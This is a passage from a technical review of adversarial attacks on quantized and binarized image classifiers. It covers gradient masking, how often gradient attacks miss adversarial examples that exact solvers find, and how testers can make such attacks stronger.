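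The DLR loss of Croce and Hein also fixes much of the problem. PGD with this loss reduced accuracy to 0% on the ResNet-18 with binary weights and to 4.57% on the fully binary one. Square Attack reduced it to 0.41% and 21.45%, respectively. On the fully binary network, both attacks missed adversarial examples found with the rescaled cross-entropy.

Dividing the scores by a fixed number is less reliable. On adversarially trained networks, setting β to 0.1 weakened PGD, raising the floating-point network's accuracy under attack from 48.73% to 61.27%. These networks already tend to be less confident. Shrinking their scores makes all the wrong classes look almost equally likely, so the attack's steps probably go partly toward classes the network can't be made to predict.

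Gupta and Ajanthan tested only binary networks, though they believe the problem extends to networks quantized to several bits. They also found binary networks without the problem. On ImageNet, where binary networks usually keep the first and last layers in floating point and each layer has its own scaling factors, ordinary FGSM and PGD succeeded completely. A tester can check any network for the problem by printing the probabilities of the wrong classes and counting the zeros in the gradient.

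### A surrogate that points the wrong way

Rescaling can't help if the surrogate derivative has the wrong sign. Suppose a network has one stored input x and two hidden neurons. Neuron A outputs 3x/4 rounded down, and neuron B outputs x/2 rounded down. The correct class scores 6A, and its rival scores 8B + 1. The original input is 5, and the attacker may change it by one step.

| x | A | B | Correct class | Rival | Margin |
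|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 24 | 25 | −1 |

The straight-through estimator ignores the rounding. It gives the correct score a slope of 6 × 3/4 = 4.5 and the rival's score a slope of 8 × 1/2 = 4, so the margin appears to rise by 0.5 with every step up. IFGSM therefore moves down to 4, where the margin is still 1, and stays there, missing the attack at 6.

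Searching the parent also fails, because without rounding the margin is 0.5x − 1, which is positive at all three inputs. With rounding, both neurons' outputs happen to jump between 5 and 6, and the rival's jumps by more. The surrogate relies on average slopes, which don't show these jumps.

More steps, a different loss or another β would not change the sign of the surrogate slope. A random start would succeed one time in three, by landing on 6. Measuring the slope on the network itself also works here. The margin is 1 at 4 and −1 at 6, so the slope at 5 is (−1 − 1)/2 = −1, and the attack moves up to 6.

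In a wide network, many quantized values contribute to each score and their errors partly cancel, which helps explain why surrogate gradients work as often as they do. With fewer bits, the steps between values are larger. Galloway and colleagues studied the problem in a network small enough to plot, with two inputs and three hidden layers of two neurons each, trained to compute the logical AND of the inputs. With the middle layer binary, the network still learned a reasonable decision boundary, but its derivative had sharp edges and peaks and kept changing shape during training. When they doubled the number of hidden neurons, the derivative nearly disappeared. Changing the input looked useful in only two regions, with little indication of direction, and an attacker who had exhausted those could only guess.

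They regard this kind of masking as harder to overcome than oversized scores. The two can also interact. For one image of a handwritten 1, changing a binary network's softmax temperature between 0.6 and 0.7 reversed the direction in which the FGSM change led to a wrong answer. They saw nothing similar in the floating-point network.

A tester can detect the problem by comparing the rise in loss that the surrogate predicts with the actual change. For a step of size α, the predicted rise is α times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, leaving out pixels that clipping holds in place. If the actual loss often falls, the surrogate may be misleading. Steps that are too long produce the same symptom in any network, so the tester should also run the comparison on the parent at the same α. To avoid depending on a single surrogate, the tester can use several surrogate slopes, random starts, measured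 slopes and transfer from the parent.

### Attacks that rounding creates or removes

Suppose a parent network computes a number v from the image and answers correctly if v is at least 0.3. The original image gives v = 0.45, and no change within the ball can bring v below 5/16 (0.3125), so the parent is robust. A quantized version rounds v to the nearest value with F fractional bits, rounding ties up, and its last layer compares the result with 0.3 in floating point.

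5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two, and 3/8 with three. Only the two-bit network makes a mistake. The second row of the table shows the opposite case, where v can fall to 0.29 within the ball and the parent has an attack.

| Lowest v in the ball | Parent | F = 1 | F = 2 | F = 3 | F = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3125 | Robust | 1/2, robust | 1/4, attack | 3/8, robust | 5/16, robust |
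| 0.29 | Attack | 1/2, robust | 1/4, attack | 1/4, attack | 5/16, robust |

An extra bit halves the largest possible rounding error, but the error in a particular number may not shrink steadily and can change sign. For 5/16, the errors with one to four bits are +3/16, −1/16, +1/16 and 0. An error that raises v protects the image, while one that lowers v exposes it. With enough bits, the error is too small to move v across the threshold, and the quantized network agrees with the parent. Until then, an added bit can create or remove an attack, so robust accuracy over a test set can also rise or fall. The rule for ties matters too, because rounding to the even neighbour would turn 5/16 into 1/4 with three bits, and that network would have an attack as well.

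A search on the parent can therefore miss attacks that work on the integer network and find attacks that fail on it. In the first row of the table, even a complete method would find no attack on the parent, although the two-bit network has one. In the second row, the parent's attack fails on the one-bit and four-bit networks. The tester can detect a false alarm by running the integer network on the image, but has no such check for a missed attack. A proof that the parent is robust applies to the integer network only if the parent's margin is larger than the most that accumulated rounding errors could reduce it.

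Attacks of this kind also occur in large networks at 8 bits. In *Spear*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) look for images on which a compressed network fails and its parent doesn't. They train a separate network to alter images. Its loss is low when the parent and the compressed version agree on the original images but disagree on the altered ones, and when a detector network can't distinguish the two sets. In one example, the parent still correctly classifies an altered photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, while the compressed network labels it "reel".

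Yu and colleagues compared their attack with PGD on the object detector Mask R-CNN. At ε = 0.1, PGD reduced the average precision of the parent's boxes to 35.1 and that of an 8-bit version to 35.6, so the 8-bit version looked slightly more robust. Their attack brought the 8-bit version down to 33.1, so PGD had missed damage that was possible within the same limit. They report that their attack had only a trivial effect on the parent in image classification, but its objective rewards disagreement between the two models, so we can infer little from this about the parent's own robustness.

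Any image, altered or not, on which the integer network and its parent disagree is a warning sign for a tester. The basic remedy is to search the integer network's own margin. The search has a better chance of finding attacks that only rounding creates if extra runs start from images where the two networks disagree, or where the integer network's margin is much smaller than the parent's.

### Does quantization itself protect a network?

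The argument that quantization protects networks began with Galloway and colleagues' work on binary networks. They proposed robustness to some attacks as a benefit of low precision, in addition to speed and memory savings, but they also identified the gradient masking described above. Their main evidence comes from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class. After 100 iterations, almost all their floating-point networks had zero accuracy on MNIST, while the largest plain binary network still had 22%, which fell to about 19% after 1,000 iterations.

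Binary networks that drew some of their weights at random on every forward pass resisted the attack even better. The smallest had 71% accuracy after 100 iterations and 38% after 1,000. Galloway and colleagues explain that the attack makes little progress because the network is different at each step.

These figures reflect the limits of the search more than the robustness of the networks. Carlini and Wagner's attack sets no fixed limit on the size of the change to the input, so every failure means the search missed an adversarial example that exists. The drop from 71% to 38% also shows that the search on the random network was far from finished. A better test would have averaged the gradient over many draws of the weights, which is the standard way to attack random defences.

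On MNIST, by contrast, transfer attacks from a substitute network hurt plain binary networks more than floating-point ones. Accuracy under attack was 39% to 55% for the binary networks and 73% to 79% for the floating-point ones. On CIFAR-10, where the binary networks had a scaling factor, binary and floating-point networks did about equally badly, with accuracies of 22% to 23% and 20% to 21%, respectively.

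Results with adversarial training also don't clearly show that binary networks are more robust. With PGD training, the largest scaled binary network on MNIST kept 85.6% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3, against 85% for its floating-point counterpart, but the smallest kept 67% against 80%. FGSM is too weak an attack to support further conclusions. Gupta and Ajanthan attacked adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with several stronger methods, and binary networks were less robust in that comparison: the most effective attack left 47% accuracy in floating point and between 39% and 42% with binary weights.

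#### A study that finds resistance at every width

*On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024) concludes that quantization offers some resistance to attacks with and without gradients. It tests networks trained from scratch at six widths from 1 to 16 bits, each attacked directly with five methods. The table shows accuracy under FGSM on images the network had classified correctly, and the average size of the changes that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed on CIFAR-10, measured as the Euclidean distance between the original and changed images.

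| Bits | MNIST, FGSM at ε = 0.25 | CIFAR-10, FGSM at ε = 0.05 | CIFAR-10, distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.5% | 13.7% | 0.82 |
| 2 | 75.0% | 20.6% | 0.36 |
| 4 | 71.5% | 29.2% | 0.25 |
| 8 | 67.8% | 29.9% | 0.16 |
| 16 | 48.0% | 36.7% | 0.11 |
| Floating point | 33.7% | 11.9% | 0.11 |

According to the study, coarse activations filter out small changes. The FGSM results on MNIST fit this explanation, since accuracy under attack falls as bits are added. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rises with more bits, and the 16-bit network appears three times as resistant as the floating-point one. Its rounding steps are too small to plausibly explain that difference. The networks came from separate training runs, and the quantization method also limits the range of activations, so the networks differ in more than the number of bits.

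The increasing distance in the last column is better evidence of protection. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on practically every CIFAR-10 image at every bit width, but it needed changes more than seven times as large at 1 bit as in floating point. However, this distance is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The attack ran for 25 iterations at a time and used gradients computed through rounded activations, and worse gradients would also produce longer distances.

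The study also used the Boundary Attack, which needs no gradient. It starts from a random image that the network misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. At 1 bit, the resulting images remained heavily distorted, even after 1,000 iterations on MNIST, and some were unrecognisable. The study presents this as further evidence of resistance. But on the 1-bit CIFAR-10 network, the Boundary Attack stopped after 12 iterations at an average distance of 2.8. Carlini and Wagner's attack had found adversarial examples at 0.82, so the Boundary Attack's distances there mostly reflect an unfinished search. On MNIST, the Boundary Attack came closer to the original image on all the networks with 2 to 16 bits than on the floating-point one.

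None of the five methods was PGD, and none rescaled the scores. The study attributes FGSM's failures to gradient masking but still counts them as robustness. It also describes earlier work in which quantized activations hindered FGSM and the basic iterative method, while SPSA and Carlini and Wagner's attack remained effective. This is the pattern to expect if adversarial examples existed but the gradient did not lead to them.

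#### Why reviews find contradictory results

*Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023) reviews six studies of quantization, five of them on adversarial attacks. For quantization without adversarial training, it reports one study with a positive effect on robustness and one with a negative effect. The study with the positive effect tested compressed ImageNet classifiers with FGSM, the basic iterative method and transfer attacks. The study with the negative effect tested networks with quantized activations, using one-step and iterative attacks, including PGD. Several studies that combined quantization with adversarial training found an improvement, but the training may have caused it. Another study, which used only FGSM, found that quantizing the weights made no difference once the attack exceeded a critical strength.

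The studies differ in which parts of the network they quantize, how many bits they use, how they train the network and which attack they run, so their results can conflict without any of them being wrong. The review's table omits Gupta and Ajanthan's work and lists no attack that corrects for the scale of the scores. Research on other forms of compression is no more settled, and Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) call it "equivocal" in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*. Their own results show that pruning and low-rank weights make networks more vulnerable.

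#### Work from 2025 and 2026

The claim of protection still holds for very low precision and small changes. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports that 2-bit and 4-bit networks kept higher accuracy than 32-bit ones at small ε under FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and an iterative attack with momentum. Their accuracy fell more steeply as ε grew. A staircase would produce this pattern if small changes stayed on a flat stretch and larger ones crossed the edges, and some of the protection may be real.

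AutoAttack makes the result stronger than one from FGSM alone. But two of its four attacks, Auto-PGD with the DLR loss and Square Attack, missed adversarial examples on Gupta and Ajanthan's fully binary ResNet-18, so AutoAttack may also make a low-bit network look too robust. The same paper found that adversarial patches, which change a small area of the image without the per-pixel limit, transferred readily from a 32-bit network to versions with 8, 4 and 2 bits.

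*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey of language models on small devices, argues instead that the resistance of heavily quantized networks gives a false sense of security, because transfer attacks are often more successful against them than against the originals. Galloway and colleagues' MNIST results support this, but their CIFAR-10 results show hardly any difference. The survey also recommends averaging gradients over random transformations, though on a network with fixed rounding this still requires a surrogate or measured slopes.

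In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) found that 8-bit quantization gave no protection to networks that use brain recordings to determine which of four movements a person is imagining. They used data from nine people and attacked the networks using PGD with 20 steps and five random starts. The table shows results for EEGNet, one of the two architectures they tested, at ε = 0.005 in standardised units.

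| Version | No attack | Direct PGD | PGD transferred from floating point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating point | 57.39% | 22.83% | – |
| 8-bit, converted after training | 57.42% | 22.57% | 22.78% |
| 8-bit, retrained with rounding | 57.45% | 22.52% | 22.70% |

Vanishing gradients are unlikely to explain why some attacks on the 8-bit networks failed. If the gradients had been hidden, the transferred attacks should have done better than the direct ones, but they did very slightly worse. PGD was also at least as strong as FGSM at every ε, and in a pilot run, 50 steps gave the same accuracy as 10.

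The experiment is less informative about attacks that exist only after rounding. The gradients of the floating-point and 8-bit networks had the same sign for about 98.6% of input components, so direct and transferred PGD took nearly the same steps and would probably miss the same attacks. Rehman and Shafique ran their attacks on simulated 8-bit networks, then checked the converted versions on a small Nvidia computer, which kept some layers in floating point. The simulated and deployed networks gave the same answer in 95% to 98% of cases. In the other 2% to 5%, an attack may work in the simulation but fail on the device, or the reverse.

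## How many attacks it misses, measured against exact methods

Counting the attacks IFGSM misses requires knowing whether an attack exists for each image. Giacobbe and colleagues determined this for a small MNIST classifier at five bit widths, then ran IFGSM on the same images.

The classifier has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs, or 890 neurons counting the inputs. It was trained in floating point with every neuron capped at 7, then converted to 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 bits, with 2 to 6 of those bits holding the fraction. All five versions cover the range from −8 to just under 8, and each extra bit halves the gap between representable values. At 6 bits the gap is 0.25, so rounding to the nearest value turns any weight smaller than 0.125 in magnitude into zero. This probably explains much of the 6-bit version's poor accuracy.

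The experiment used the first 300 images of the MNIST test set, with ε = 1 grey level for the first 200 and ε = 2 for the other 100.

### Turning the network into a formula

An SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") looks for values that make a formula true, or proves that there are none. Giacobbe and colleagues used Boolector, a solver for formulas about bit vectors, which are fixed-length strings of bits with the operations of a processor. Their formula combines three conditions:

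1. Every pixel is within ε of its original value.
2. Every neuron has exactly the value that the integer network would compute.
3. At least one wrong class scores higher than the correct one.

A solution is an attack. A proof that no solution exists is a proof that the image is robust.

For the second condition, the formula encodes the integer neuron's arithmetic, with one variable for the weighted sum, one for the shifted sum plus the bias, and one for the clamped output. The shift in the formula drops the same bits as the shift on the device, so the formula models rounding exactly. The variables are wide enough that no sum can overflow.

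The order of addition greatly affected the time per image. If the formula adds the products one after another, as a device does, a neuron with 784 inputs becomes a chain of 783 additions, each depending on the one before. Giacobbe and colleagues instead repeatedly split the list of products in half, so that each product goes through at most ten additions. The total is the same because integers can be added in any order if nothing overflows. The table gives the median time per image, with a limit of 16 hours.

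| Order of addition | 6 bits | 7 bits | 8 bits | 9 bits | 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 3 h 25 min | Out of time | Out of time | Out of time | Out of time |
| Balanced halves | 18 min | 1 h 29 min | 3 h 41 min | 5 h 34 min | 8 h 58 min |

Four extra bits made the check about 30 times slower. Three other solvers ran out of time or memory even at 6 bits. On a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons, Boolector took a median of 3 hours 39 minutes at 6 bits and did not finish any checks at 7 bits or more.

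The encoding also works for questions other than misclassification. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores and computed how far its predictions could differ for two students who differed only in gender. The largest possible gap was 22 points at 6 bits and 15 at 10 bits, although the average error hardly changed. A gradient search could only have given a lower bound on the largest gap.

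### What IFGSM missed

At least one method timed out on 56 of the 300 images, which left 244 for the comparison. Giacobbe and colleagues report the following shares of those 244 images. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Network | Robust | Attack missed by IFGSM | "True positives" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-bit | 69.7% | 1.2% | 30.3% | 101.2% |
| 7-bit | 86.5% | 1.6% | 13.5% | 101.6% |
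| 8-bit | 88.9% | 0.8% | 11.1% | 100.8% |
| 9-bit | 91.4% | 0.8% | 8.6% | 100.8% |
| 10-bit | 91.4% | 0% | 8.6% | 100% |
| Floating-point | 91.4% | 0% | 8.6% | 100% |

The miss rate of 1% or 2% is a share of all images, most of which have no attack to miss, so it understates how often IFGSM misses an attack that exists. The column labels also can't all be right, because the robust images and the "true positives" already add up to 100%. The "true positives" must therefore be all the images that aren't robust, including the ones IFGSM missed. Giacobbe and colleagues had published the same figures in their 2019 preprint.

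Some non-robust images don't test the search, because the network misclassifies them without any change. The search is tested only on images that the network classifies correctly and for which an attack exists. The number of these images follows from the difference between standard and robust accuracy, both of which the paper gives for the 244 images.

The next table is calculated from the published percentages. One image is 0.41% of 244, so each percentage matches only one whole number of images.

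| Network | Correct without attack | Robust | Correct, but an attack exists | Missed by IFGSM | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-bit | 179 | 170 | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| 7-bit | 224 | 211 | 13 | 4 | 31% |
| 8-bit | 225 | 217 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 9-bit | 230 | 223 | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| 10-bit | 233 | 223 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Floating-point | 231 | 223 | 8 | 0 | 0% |

Across networks quantized to between 6 and 9 bits, IFGSM missed 11 of 37 attacks, or about 30%. These misses overstated robust accuracy by only 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points, because so few images can be attacked with changes of one or two grey levels.

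### How far to trust the recount

The recount assumes that an already misclassified image counts as a success for IFGSM, as it does in any search that tests its starting point, and that "robust" means robust with the correct label. The paper's formal definition requires only that the predicted label stay the same as for the original image, whether or not it is correct. Under that definition, subtracting robust from standard accuracy would not give the number of attackable images, and the misses would be 3 of 74, 4 of 33, 2 of 27, 2 of 21 and 0 of 21. But Giacobbe and colleagues describe the non-robust images as about 4% of the sample, which fits the difference between the two accuracies and not the 9% to 30% in the "true positives" column. The higher miss rates are therefore probably right.

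The paper's text says that 10% of the non-robust images were missed at 7 bits, but its table gives 4 of 33, or 12%. The text may contain the same double count as the row sums, since adding the misses to the "true positives" a second time would give 4 of 37, or 11%.

The counts are very small. Three misses in nine are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true miss rate anywhere from 7% to 70%. If IFGSM missed a quarter of all attacks at 10 bits, it would still find ten out of ten about 6% of the time. The rows also share the same 244 images, so an image that is hard for IFGSM to attack can count as a miss at several bit widths. The results suggest that IFGSM does worse at low precision, but they can't show how the miss rate changes from one bit width to the next.

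The 56 images missing from the comparison could matter more than the 11 misses. It isn't clear which program timed out on them, because the paper also reports that Boolector with balanced sums finished every check. If the slow images were close to a decision boundary, the comparison left out many cases where attacks are rare and hard to find, and the true miss rate would be higher. The tables also combine the images tested at ε = 1 with those tested at ε = 2.

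The biggest gap in the paper is its description of the attack. Giacobbe and colleagues give no step size, number of iterations, number of restarts or loss for IFGSM, and they don't explain how they obtained a gradient through the rounding. They cite the conference version of the paper by Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues for the method, but the clipping rule in that version is ambiguous. The dashes for false positives in their table are correct if every reported attack was inside the ball, but they may have assumed this without checking.

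### Checking the parent instead

Giacobbe and colleagues also tested the common shortcut of verifying the floating-point parent and assuming that the verdict holds for the integer network. They ran Reluplex, a complete verifier for ReLU networks, on the real-number version of the parent. The results below are again shares of the 244 images.

| Integer network | Both robust | Only the integer network has an attack | Only the parent has an attack | Both have one |
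|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-bit | 66.4% | 25.0% | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| 7-bit | 84.8% | 6.6% | 1.6% | 7.0% |
| 8-bit | 88.5% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 8.2% |
| 9-bit | 91.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 8.2% |
| 10-bit | 91.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 8.2% |

At 6 bits, the parent's verdict was wrong for 28% of the images. The dangerous errors are in the second column, which counts vulnerable images that a tester would call robust. There were 61 at 6 bits, 16 at 7, 7 at 8, and one each at 9 and 10. IFGSM on the integer network missed 3, 4, 2, 2 and 0 vulnerable images at the same precisions. At 6 to 8 bits, its incomplete search therefore missed fewer vulnerable images than a complete proof about the parent.

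However, the 6-bit network must have misclassified at least 52 of the 61 images without any attack, because only nine of its non-robust images were correctly classified to begin with. Running the integer network once on each original image would have revealed these errors.

On images where both networks have an attack, the parent's attack failed on the integer network 8%, 6%, 10%, 20% and 20% of the time at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 bits respectively. The paper interprets the rise as a sign that attacks must be more precisely targeted at higher precision. But the percentages match 1 of 13, 1 of 17, 2 of 20, 4 of 20 and 4 of 20 images, which is too few to establish a trend. They also leave out images on which the parent's attack could not succeed because the integer network is robust. With those included, 9 of the parent's 21 attacks failed at 6 bits, and between 3 and 5 failed at each of the other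 widths.

### An exact program for binarized networks

*Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina, 2018) compared iterative FGSM with the best possible attack on binarized networks, which are quantized to one bit.

Khalil and colleagues begin with a plot that shows why the gradient may be misleading. They vary a single input over a small range and plot the two class scores of a binarized network with three hidden layers of 30 neurons. Beside this, they plot the scores of the same network with each sign function replaced by the hard tanh, the surrogate from which FGSM gets its gradient. The two scores relate to each other quite differently in the two networks. The plot is only an illustration, since it covers one input of one small network, but it led them to look for attacks that don't use a surrogate.

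Their exact method is a mixed-integer linear program, like the one that Tjeng and colleagues built for ReLU networks. The goal is to maximise

score of the target class − score of the predicted class,

where the target is the class with the second-highest score on the original image. A positive value means that the attack has succeeded. Each neuron has a real-valued sum a and a variable h that is 1 if the neuron outputs +1 and 0 if it outputs −1. The next layer receives 2h − 1, which converts h back to +1 or −1. Two constraints link the variables:

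a ≤ U·h and a ≥ L·(1 − h),

where L and U are the lowest and highest values that a can take. With h = 1, a has to lie between 0 and U, and with h = 0 it has to lie between L and 0. The pixels can change by any real amount up to ε, as long as they stay between 0 and 1.

Constraints of this form, known as big-M constraints, make the program slow to solve. To avoid trying every on/off combination of neurons, a solver first lets h take any value between 0 and 1 and uses the result as a bound on what an attack could achieve. Take a neuron with L = −100 and U = 100 whose sum is −50. In the real network it is off and sends −1. In the relaxed problem, h may be as high as 0.5, so the neuron may send 0. With hundreds of neurons half on in this way, the bound is far too loose, and the solver has to split many of them into separate cases. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized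 Neural Network Verification Problem*, give this gap between the relaxed and the real problem as the reason the natural formulation is often hard to solve.

The program's attacks may fail on a device for two reasons. First, if a neuron's sum is exactly zero, the constraints let h be 0 or 1, whereas the sign function always gives +1. Batch normalisation, a rescaling step that these networks use between layers, makes an exact zero unlikely, but a forward pass should still confirm each attack. Second, the program treats pixels as real numbers, so the rounding that happens when an image is saved may undo the attack. Kim and Luedtke avoid both problems by leaving a gap between the "on" and "off" ranges and restricting pixels to a grid of whole steps.

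For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, the solver found the optimum for every test image at ε = 0.01 (2.55 grey levels) in 27 seconds on average. With 200 neurons per layer, the average was 777 seconds. For larger networks or larger ε, most runs reached the time limit, and the program returned the best attack it had found.

### How IProp works

Khalil and colleagues therefore devised IProp ("integer propagation"), which splits the large program into one small program per layer and works backwards from the scores to the pixels.

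Consider a neuron in the last hidden layer. If its weight is +1 to the target class and −1 to the predicted class, it should output +1. If the weights are the other way round, it should output −1. If they are equal, it doesn't matter. Setting every neuron this way would give the best possible scores, but usually no change within ε can achieve that. IProp aims for a few neurons at a time:

1. Start from the original image and record the output of every neuron.
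2. In the last hidden layer, keep the neurons that already have their ideal value as goals. Pick a few of the others at random and add their ideal values to the goals.
3. Find outputs for the layer before that meet as many of these goals as possible. If several solutions are equally good, take the one that changes the fewest neurons from their present values.
4. Use those outputs as the goals for the layer before, and continue back to the first hidden layer.
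5. Find a change to the pixels, within ε, that meets as many of the first layer's goals as possible.
6. Run the real network on the changed image. Keep the change if it improves the difference in scores, and go back to step 2.

Suppose the predicted class leads the target class by 20. Flipping a neuron from the wrong value to the ideal one closes the gap by 4, because the target's score rises by 2 and the predicted class's score falls by 2. Five flips produce a tie, and a sixth changes the prediction. IProp first tries to flip 5% of the layer's neurons, which is five in a layer of 100, and halves this number whenever five rounds pass without improvement.

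The programs for the hidden layers do not include ε, so without the preference for small changes in step 3, their solutions could require outputs that no permitted image can produce. Each one-layer program is still NP-hard, but the solver usually finished it in a few seconds for layers of 100 to 500 neurons.

IProp uses the network's real sign functions throughout and needs no gradient. It can still miss attacks, because the best outputs for one layer may be unreachable from the layer before and a local search can get stuck. Kim and Luedtke point out that IProp can show that an image is vulnerable but can't prove that an image is robust.

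### IProp, iterative FGSM and the optimum

Khalil and colleagues trained networks with two to five hidden layers and 100 to 500 neurons per layer on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Accuracy was 90% to 95% on MNIST and 80% to 90% on Fashion-MNIST. They attacked 100 test images from each. They describe a limit of three minutes per image for every method, but in their results they report a limit of 1,800 seconds (30 minutes) for the exact program. Its average of 777 seconds is possible only with the longer limit, so it may have had ten times as long as the other two methods.

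Khalil and colleagues show the share of images on which each attack succeeded in bar charts, without printing the values, so their results don't give a miss rate. On small networks with small ε, where the optimum is known, IProp came close to it, while FGSM, which they call "severely suboptimal", often fell well short. IProp also did better than FGSM on nearly all the other combinations of network and ε, including those with ε = 0.005, which is slightly more than one grey level.

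A plot of progress over time on MNIST is more useful for judging the settings. FGSM improved little after about 30 seconds, while IProp kept finding better attacks and usually overtook it a few seconds later. Running FGSM for five seconds and starting IProp from the result could raise IProp's success rate significantly. The gradient is therefore a quick way to find a good starting point, even on a binarized network, and a search over the neurons can then improve on that point.

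The baseline's settings are again incomplete. Khalil and colleagues call it the iterative version of FGSM but don't give the step size or mention restarts. In the conference abstract of *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, they call it PGD, which may mean that it used random starts or may just be another name for the same method. It is also unclear whether the hard tanh replaced the sign function only in the backward pass or in the forward pass as well. If it was used in both, FGSM was attacking a different network from the one being tested.

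### A larger count on binarized networks

*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* gives the numbers missing from Khalil and colleagues' bar charts. It compares 100-step PGD with an exact solver on convolutional networks trained to resist attacks. The 6-bit to 10-bit experiment had a small sample and timeouts, but this comparison uses the full test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the solver decided every image in the table. The last column, again calculated from the counts, is the share of correctly classified, attackable images on which PGD failed.

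| Data and ε | Network | No attack | Under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small | 97.44% | 93.47% | 89.29% | 51% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Large | 97.46% | 95.47% | 91.68% | 66% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small | 94.31% | 80.70% | 66.42% | 51% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Large | 96.36% | 87.90% | 77.59% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small | 46.58% | 33.70% | 26.13% | 37% |
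| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Large | 47.35% | 38.22% | 30.49% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Small | 37.75% | 24.60% | 18.93% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% | 31% |

PGD missed between 30% and 66% of the attackable images, and it ranked two large MNIST networks in the wrong order. When tested at ε = 0.1, the network trained for ε = 0.1 had a higher accuracy under PGD than the one trained for ε = 0.3 (95.47% against 94.82%), but a lower exact robust accuracy (91.68% against 93.71%).

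Binarization doesn't explain all of these misses, because PGD also missed attacks on floating-point networks with the same architectures, according to earlier results listed in the paper. Some of the exact checks on those networks timed out, so the share of attacks missed on the small architecture is known only as a range. On MNIST, PGD missed 17% to 18% at ε = 0.1 and 66% to 68% at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, it missed 16% to 26% at ε = 2/255 and 23% to 32% at ε = 8/255. At the smaller ε, PGD missed more on the small binarized network on both datasets. At the larger ε, it missed more on the floating-point network on MNIST and about as much on both networks on CIFAR-10. The binarized and floating-point networks were trained with different methods, and the PGD settings may also differ.

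The binarized networks also round their input coarsely. On MNIST, one input step is 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly more than the full width of the ball at ε = 0.3. Each pixel can therefore take at most two values inside the ball, and many can't change. Networks that accept all 256 grey levels, like those of Giacobbe and colleagues, could have quite different miss rates.

### Would a better-tuned attack have found them?

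Giacobbe and colleagues and Khalil and colleagues each compared a gradient attack with the true answer on small networks and found that it missed attacks within one to three grey levels. Neither group ran a tuned version of the attack, so the misses could be due to IFGSM itself or to the settings used.

Oversized scores are a likely cause of missed attacks, but they cannot explain the misses in Khalil and colleagues' experiment, where FGSM increased the difference between two scores directly, without a softmax that could flatten the gradient. They probably don't explain Giacobbe and colleagues' misses either, because those scores are capped at 7, which is too low for the softmax to flatten the gradient much. Even if Giacobbe and colleagues forgot to divide the stored scores by 2^F, the flattening should have been worst at 10 bits, where stored scores can reach 448, yet IFGSM missed nothing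 there.

The number of steps is a more plausible explanation for some of Giacobbe and colleagues' misses. Two thirds of their original 300 images had ε = 1, for which the 2016 rule of Kurakin and colleagues gives 1.25 iterations. If they followed that rule and rounded down, they ran plain FGSM on those images, which tries only one changed version of each. A few dozen steps and random starts might have found several of the 11 missed attacks. This would have taken seconds, while the solver took hours. The paper doesn't report running a tuned attack on those 11 cases, which would test this explanation directly because the solver has already shown that each has an attack.

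More steps alone would probably not have closed the gap in Khalil and colleagues' experiment, because FGSM stopped improving long before it reached the time limit. Random starts or a different surrogate slope might have helped.

*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* reports that the share of attacks PGD missed varied with the surrogate. For large CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255, PGD missed 48% of the attackable images with the hard tanh, 43% with the smooth tanh, and 31% with a smooth tanh whose slope was tuned to make PGD as successful as possible. Each network was trained with the same surrogate used to attack it, so part of the improvement may come from differences between the networks. Adding attacks found by the solver to the training data raised exact robust accuracy from 20.08% to 22.55%, but PGD still missed 31% of the attackable images.

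Even that isn't the strongest attack, because the paper mentions neither restarts nor rescaled scores. Rescaling was enough for Gupta and Ajanthan to break practically every image on their undefended binary networks, so their attack missed almost nothing. But they used ε = 8, where nearly every image on an undefended network has a successful attack, and probably many. Successful attacks are much rarer at ε = 1 or 2, or on a network trained to resist them.

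## What to do and what to report when the attack finds nothing

Poor settings may explain many of the attacks that IFGSM misses, so a tester whose attack finds nothing should improve the attack before looking for a proof of robustness. It makes sense to start with the quickest steps. Once the deployed network has misclassified the saved image, the result is final and that image needs no further work.

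### The order of work

1. Check the gradient. Count the pixels where it is nonzero, print the probabilities of the wrong classes, and compare the predicted rise in the loss with the actual one. This takes seconds.
2. Repair the gradient. Give the rounding a surrogate derivative, divide the stored scores by 2^F, and rescale them if the network is still too confident. Restarts can't replace this step: on Gupta and Ajanthan's binary CIFAR-10 networks, one rescaled start did better than 20 ordinary ones.
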